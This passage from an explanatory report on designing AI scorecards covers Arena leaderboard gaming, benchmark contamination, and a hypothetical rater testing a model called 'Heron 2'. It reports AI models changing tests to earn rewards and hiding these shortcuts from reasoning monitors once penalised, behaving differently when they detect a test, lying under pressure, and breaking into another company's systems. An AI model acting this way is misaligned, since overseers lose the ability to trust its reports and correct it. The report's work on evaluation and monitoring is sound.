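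The highest of many scores is partly luck, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer submits identical models whose true score is 1,200, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of ten scores will be about 1,215, and the highest of 27 will be about 1,220.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice without telling its operator, LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's correct, but a developer that sees both scores before deciding which model to release can take advantage of the noise.

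LMArena's better argument is that it ranks only released models and keeps collecting votes on them, so the effect of early luck fades. It estimates that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive. This is more convincing than the simulation by Singh and colleagues. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and 50 points from 20 versions in another. As LMArena points out, the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose.

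More votes don't solve the problem when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of another model. The versions had done about equally well in the researchers' own tests, but they scored 1,059 and 1,097 on Arena, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it a benefit that private testing helps developers find their best models. But the best model on Arena is the one voters prefer, which may not be the most accurate or safest.

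Meta went further with Llama 4 Maverick by entering a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). People who chose Llama 4 because of its rank could therefore have ended up with a different model from the one that earned it.

Both sides of this dispute have something at stake. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and Arena now sells evaluations to developers. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

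The criticism seems to have improved the ranking. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after release. If a developer offers a model on Arena before its general release and the public later gets a different version, Arena removes the model from the ranking. But developers may still test several versions and keep the results private. Willison had complained that Arena's first reply skipped over this problem.

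Arena measures preference, not safety or honesty, but the same trick would work on a safety benchmark. A rater can largely prevent it by testing the released model itself or by requiring the developer to publish every result.

### Training for the test

A model's training data may also include a benchmark's questions and answers, which lets the model repeat answers it couldn't have worked out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web.

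Training on questions like the test's can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, but varied how much of it came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts that resemble Arena's. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the one trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The extra Arena data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

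LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's. But a correlation across many models may not hold for one that a developer has trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is stronger evidence about ArenaHard itself, where a model's score doubled without a similar improvement elsewhere.

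Secret questions make this kind of training harder, but they may not stay secret. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt a tester sends. A tester who uses the same questions for years therefore relies on the developer not to train on them.

Even new questions are an imperfect check, because some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reported.

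### A penalty that hid the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. One sign is a plan to take a shortcut that earns a reward in training without doing the task properly, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In October 2026, Google described the effects of accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well.

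According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who counted only suspicious words would report a large improvement, even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

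This was a small training run, not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

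A scorecard could cause the same problem if it gave points for reasoning that contained no suspicious statements. Developers would have a reason to train models not to make those statements, and testers would lose one of the few signs that something was wrong.

### Which criteria resist gaming?

A criterion resists gaming if the cheapest way to score well is to do what the rater wants to encourage.

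| What the rater checks | Cheapest way to score better |
|---|---|
| Whether an outlet names its owner | Name the owner |
| Whether a company has a safety framework | Write one that commits the company to little |
| Whether a company has signed a pledge | Sign it and then ignore it |
| Answers to a fixed set of public questions | Train the model on the questions |
| Whether a model's reasoning mentions shortcuts | Train the model not to mention them |
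| Errors in randomly chosen recent articles | Check facts, or publish fewer checkable claims |
| Answers that a released model gives to new questions | Improve the model, or make it decline more often |

Simple disclosures do well by this standard, but they cover only a small part of what readers and users care about. Checking what a company does is more useful. For example, a rater could count how many of a company's last ten models had a model card on release day. The company could improve that record only by publishing the cards, and it would take several releases to make up for a bad year.

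Tests that use new questions or randomly chosen articles also work well, because the rated party can't prepare for each one. The remaining weaknesses of these tests are easier to measure than a vague promise. For example, if a model declines to answer more often, the tester can report that next to its error rate.

A test can reward the wrong thing even when nobody is trying to game it. Until September 2026, one of Arena's scores for AI agents measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 15 would have scored 75%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that models earned no credit for getting things right the first time, so Arena changed the score to include every turn.

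To keep this resistance, raters have to write new questions or check new articles for every edition. A model's score may then drop because the new questions are harder. Testers can limit this problem by also giving the new questions to last year's models, if the developers still make those models available.

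## How should an AI scorecard be built?

An AI scorecard should give a specific version of a model separate scores, show how uncertain each score is, and withdraw the scores when the model changes. Current scorecards each do part of this. Every rule in this design has a drawback, and some rules conflict with each other.

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Tarn releases a model called Heron 2 in March. A nonprofit rater wants to tell businesses how honest and safe the model is as a chatbot for the public.

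### Before the tests

The rater first declares that it will score the March version of Heron 2, at its default effort setting, talking to adults in English. It will score Tarn's release practices separately. Naming the version and setting keeps readers from applying the score to others, where the model may guess far more often. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that evaluators also list what they left out, and that nobody extend a finding to a whole developer or brand. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. Such a narrow scope limits coverage, because every extra language or setting needs another round of tests.

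A scorecard can score the company and the model separately, with a different expiry date for each score. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, wants auditors to look at organisations instead of single models, its founder, Miles Brundage, said in a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). A company score is useful because a company may use a model internally long before release and replace it soon after release. But a business that is about to buy Heron 2 also needs a score for that model.

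The rater publishes its criteria and scoring instructions in January, before the release. It then can't adjust them to help or hurt Tarn, and readers can compare this year's scores with last year's. A fixed plan may miss a danger that someone discovers in February, but the rater can describe it in a note and start scoring it in the next edition.

The rater also decides in January not to use letter grades, because a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's grade on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.28. If buyers insist on labels, the rater can include "too close to call" for any score whose range includes a threshold between labels.

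### Testing the model

The rater tests Heron 2 through an ordinary paid account, so that Tarn can't submit a specially prepared version. Tarn could close the account, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats, and that some have called for legal protection.

For honesty, the rater uses 500 public scenarios and 1,000 that it has kept secret. Like MASK's, the scenarios pressure the model to contradict its own neutral answers. Heron 2 lies in 30 of the public scenarios (6%) and 120 of the secret ones (12%). The standard error of the difference is:

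√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The gap of 6 points is about four times as large as chance would typically produce, so chance is a poor explanation. The secret scenarios might be harder, so the rater also runs both sets on Heron 1, which Tarn released before the public scenarios existed. Heron 1 lies in about 15% of each set, so the secret scenarios don't seem to be harder, and Tarn has probably trained Heron 2 on the public scenarios or similar ones. A rater with only public scenarios would have reported half the true rate. The drawbacks of secret scenarios are that the rater must keep writing new ones and outsiders can't check them.

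A model may also answer the same question differently each time, which is one reason Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that a single test can't verify a system. The rater runs each scenario five times and counts the most common result. It should also report the share of scenarios in which Heron 2 lied at least once, since a customer may get the lie. But running 1,000 scenarios five times gives less information than running 5,000 different scenarios once, because answers to the same scenario tend to be alike.

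### Choosing the reviewers

An AI judge scores most of the answers, and six human reviewers check a random sample because AI judges make obvious mistakes. The rater mixes Tarn's answers with those of other models and removes the names, so a reviewer who admires Tarn can't favour it.

The reviewers then grade Tarn's release practices from written evidence. Blind grading works less well here, because any expert would recognise a famous company's safety framework. The rater therefore relies on reviewers with differing views. Two want stricter AI regulation, two oppose it and two have taken no public position. They grade alone before any discussion, so that they reach any agreement independently.

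This panel is harder to recruit than one drawn from a single circle of experts. Forum AI, describing its own panels in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, objects that a perfectly balanced head count can get in the way of finding independent thinkers who understand other perspectives. Such people would make better reviewers, but outsiders can check a reviewer's public positions much more easily than their independence of thought.

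### Letting the developer reply

Tarn gets ten working days to point out factual errors before publication. Without this step, a rater will sooner or later publish a mistake the company could have caught. The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings requires raters to notify a company at least two full working days before they first issue its rating. Two days may be enough to correct a date, but not to examine a test of 1,000 scenarios. A longer period delays the scores and gives Tarn more time to lobby, so the rater sets the deadline in advance and publishes Tarn's reply.

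Tarn can't dispute failures it hasn't seen, but showing them reveals secret scenarios. The rater shows Tarn 30 of the 120 failures, chosen at random, and won't use those scenarios again. Tarn disputes six, and two people who had no part in the scoring agree that three of those six scenarios were faulty. If the same share of the other scenarios is faulty, about 12 of the 120 failures came from faulty scenarios.

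The rater now has to recheck all 1,000 scenarios, because rechecking only the failures would miss the faults that helped Heron 2. It finds 20 faulty scenarios, including 12 that Heron 2 had failed. It removes all 20 from every model's results, because otherwise developers that complain would get better scores than those that don't. That leaves Heron 2 with 108 failures in 980 scenarios, or 11%.

### Publishing the scores

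The rater also gave Heron 2 2,000 factual questions, 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. It publishes these results:

| What the rater measured | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure, secret scenarios | 11% | 9–13% |
| Lies under pressure, public scenarios | 6% | 4–8% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of factual answers given | 19% | 17–21% |
| Factual questions declined | 20% | 18–22% |
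| Harmful requests fulfilled | 3% | 2–4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9% | 7–11% |
| Tarn's release practices, out of 10 | 6.0 | Reviewers gave 4, 4, 6, 7, 7 and 8 |

The percentage ranges account only for chance in which scenarios the rater wrote, not for mistakes by the AI judge or the possibility that real customers behave differently. The reviewers' reasons for their grades matter more here than the average. Tarn promises only to consider a pause if its models become dangerous. The two reviewers who gave a 4 think that promise is worthless, while the one who gave an 8 thinks a firmer promise would be unwise.

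The rater names its funders and the size of each contribution, because a hidden funder can make even an honest result look suspect. This disclosure may deter some donors. The rater also refuses to sell Tarn advice on how to improve, though a small rater may miss that income. The European Union bans ESG raters from consulting for companies or investors, and keeps the staff who produce ratings out of negotiations over fees.

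### Correcting, re-testing and expiring

The Heron 2 scores expire after six months, or sooner if Tarn replaces the March version. The score for Tarn's practices lasts a year. When the rater corrects a score, it leaves the old one visible with the date and reason for the change.

Tarn might alter the model without telling anyone, so each month the rater repeats 250 randomly chosen secret scenarios. In June Heron 2 lies in 45 of them, or 18%, an increase of 7 points, which is more than two and a half standard errors. But checking many models every month will produce some false alarms, so the rater marks the score "under review" and runs the full test again before publishing a new one. All this costs money, and the scorecard will often have gaps where old scores have expired, though a gap is more useful than a score for a model that nobody can buy any more.

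### Rules that already exist

The EU's ESG regulation is the closest thing to a legal code for a scorecard. It began to apply on 2 July 2026, according to OneStop ESG's *The EU ESG Rating Regulation Is Now Live* (2026). The EU aligned it closely with its older rules for credit rating agencies, and the same authority supervises both. Besides the rules on notice and consulting, the European Union requires raters to:

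- publish their methods and review them at least once a year
- keep records for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to replicate a rating
- have complaints investigated by people who didn't work on the rating
- keep out reviewers who worked for the rated party, or had another compromising tie to it, in the past year.

The regulation also forbids public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. An equivalent American rule would have helped NewsGuard. But regulators can pressure a rater without interfering with its scores, for example by demanding its records or restricting its customers.

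An identical law for AI would miss many scorecards, because the regulation exempts nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes. They lose the exemption if they charge companies to be rated or charge users for access. The exemption spares small groups the paperwork and leaves the burden on raters that sell something. But it would also leave a free, careless scorecard unregulated, however many people relied on it.

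Voluntary codes are less demanding. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles asks signatories to be non-partisan, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes honestly. A scorecard maker could adopt all of that with few changes, but the code doesn't cover sample sizes or secret test questions. Science Feedback includes a list of rated websites in its combined scores if the list meets three of five conditions. These conditions include a transparent method, published reasons and a commitment to non-partisanship, so a list could qualify without explaining any of its ratings.

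Rules for AI evaluators mostly concern who should inspect a developer, not how to publish a score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions for credible assessments inside companies. The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is limited outside testing, roughly what happens now, and the highest involves checks strong enough to support a treaty. A scorecard could use these levels to show how thoroughly evaluators have examined each company.

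American states have begun to pass laws too. In September 2026, California adopted a system for officially recognising evaluators that show expertise and independence and document their methods, but developers don't have to use them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. The law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. If that lets developers choose their own auditors, Illinois may repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

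### Secret tests and public checking

Keeping a test's questions secret helps stop developers from gaming it, but also makes a bad test harder to criticise. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous material and anything that would spoil the test. Under that approach, outsiders still cannot judge the individual questions.

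Secret questions also reach any developer that runs the model on its own servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused AILuminate prompts. AVERI and Google approved the software beforehand. The encrypted prompts and model then entered a sealed area of a Google server, where the hardware confirmed that only the approved software was running. This kept Google from reading the prompts and AVERI from copying the model.

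The method still has gaps. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed the confirmation that the sealed area was genuine. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and no score was published, so the pilot didn't help with public checking.

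The rater of Heron 2 could retire and publish a quarter of its secret scenarios each year, and let a second laboratory rerun the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Critics could then examine real scenarios, although a year late. This seems better than full secrecy or full openness.

### Named grades and frank reviewers

Confidential grades, like those behind the AI Safety Index, protect reviewers, but Forum AI argues for naming reviewers because well-known experts have reputations to lose and are harder to pressure quietly. But a reviewer who hopes for a research grant from Tarn might hesitate to publicly give it a 4, and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics give reviewers another reason to be careful.

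A compromise is to publish the panel's names and, separately, every grade under a code such as "Reviewer C", with each reviewer keeping the same code across companies. Readers could then see whether Reviewer C is strict with everyone or only with Tarn, and whether a gap between two companies is larger than the panel's disagreements. Someone might still guess who Reviewer C is, especially if the panel is small and its members' opinions are well known. But the risk is smaller than with signed grades, and readers learn much more than they do from an average.

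### One grade or several

A single overall grade reaches more people than a table with seven rows. Axios could tell its readers in one sentence that Anthropic came first with only a C+, and a company's directors are more likely to hear about that than about the table. The institute wants to put pressure on companies, so it has good reason to publish an overall grade.

A combined score hides what different buyers need to know. The European Union tells ESG raters to give separate environmental, social and governance ratings, but allows a combined one if the rater publishes extra information about it. For Heron 2, an AI rater could lead with the finding that the model lies in about one in nine scenarios under pressure, instead of a grade. A journalist can quote that, and nobody has to decide how many refused questions equal one lie. Separate findings are less convenient for ranking 20 models,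 so some readers will make their own averages.

### Access and independence

An assessor inside Tarn could learn things no outside test would reveal, such as whether staff ignore safety alarms. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessor would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on a company's own terms will serve developers more than the organisations and people who use their products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when an assessment is appropriate.

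Early experience supports both sides. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Investigators can therefore be given access that falls well short of what they need.

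Changing how assessors are funded would help. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that leading developers would pay into. AVERI takes no cash from these companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models and donations from some of their employees. But none of these arrangements stops a company from ending an assessor's access.

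The safest arrangement for a scorecard is to have inside assessors write reports and a separate panel, with no access of its own, do the scoring. The panel can use the reports but should mark every score that depends on evidence outsiders can't check. The panel will sometimes misjudge a company because it saw only a redacted summary. That is a real loss, but assessors who need Tarn's permission to return to its offices next year shouldn't grade it.

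### Shared standards and collusion

Raters are easier to compare when they define their questions the same way. If one rater counts a model card only on release day and another accepts it a month later, they will disagree about companies whose behaviour is clear. But shared standards were also part of the FTC's case against the advertising agencies.

The rater should therefore share its definitions and tests, but it shouldn't recommend a minimum score for buying a model or bring competing buyers together to set one. Each hospital or bank can then decide what it needs from Heron 2, as each advertiser still can under the FTC's order against WPP. This puts less pressure on Tarn, which can ignore 50 buyers with different minimums more easily than 50 with the same one. A legislature could set a common minimum openly, but the government would then have more reason to care how raters score.

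### How current scorecards compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) explains its method in enough detail to compare it with the design.

| Rule | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|
| Say what the score covers | Yes, but it covers companies, not versions of models |
| Fix criteria in advance | Partly: 35 of 37 indicators stayed the same, but reviewers choose the weights |
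| Use secret tests | It runs none of its own and relies on other groups' benchmarks |
| Choose reviewers with differing views | Partly: they differ in field and country, but several share strong concerns about AI |
| Grade blind | No |
| Let companies reply to draft grades | The method includes a survey beforehand but mentions no reply |
| Publish separate scores | Yes, six, beside the overall grade |
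| Publish ranges and individual grades | No |
| Give evidence and reasons | Yes, though reviewers can choose whether to justify a grade |
| Correct and expire | It invites corrections and appears twice a year, but grades have no expiry date |

The index does best on evidence. It publishes the material its reviewers saw and the companies' full survey answers, so a critic can grade Tarn's real counterparts from the same documents. Its survey also covers companies' financial ties to outside evaluators. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't publish the spread of grades. The institute already has those numbers, so adding them would take almost no work. A reply period would take more work, and it would fit between the start of grading on 3 June and publication in July only if the reviewers finished quickly.

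Other scorecards have strengths that the index lacks, such as AILuminate's secret prompts, Artificial Analysis's separate results for each version and effort setting, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's narrow questions, and METR's notes on what a company has redacted. Most parts of the Heron 2 scorecard are already in use somewhere, so its builders would not have to invent much.

### What no design can settle

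Suppose a rival model, Kestrel, fulfils only 1% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for Heron 2, but refuses 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 9%. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. If people make equal numbers of both kinds of request, Heron 2 is better as long as a harmful answer is less than 5.5 times as bad:

(20 − 9) ÷ (3 − 1) = 5.5

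If people make 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, the figure rises to about 545. A rater can measure the four percentages and estimate how people use the models, but no test can show how bad a harmful answer is. A figure of 545 may be far too high for a recipe that goes wrong, and it is surely far too low for help with a biological weapon. A rater can help most by publishing the calculation and letting readers put in their own number.

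The reviewers' dispute over Tarn's promise is similar. More evidence might show what companies do when a rival refuses to pause, but people would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Mistral's complaint about the AI Safety Index is partly the same kind of disagreement. The company told Axios that letting a few firms decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A panel that fears misuse more than concentrated power will score open models lower than a panel with the opposite fear.

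A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if the scenarios are secret, and behave differently. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. A rater can make its scenarios more realistic and compare the results with reports from real users, but it can't prove that Heron 2 behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
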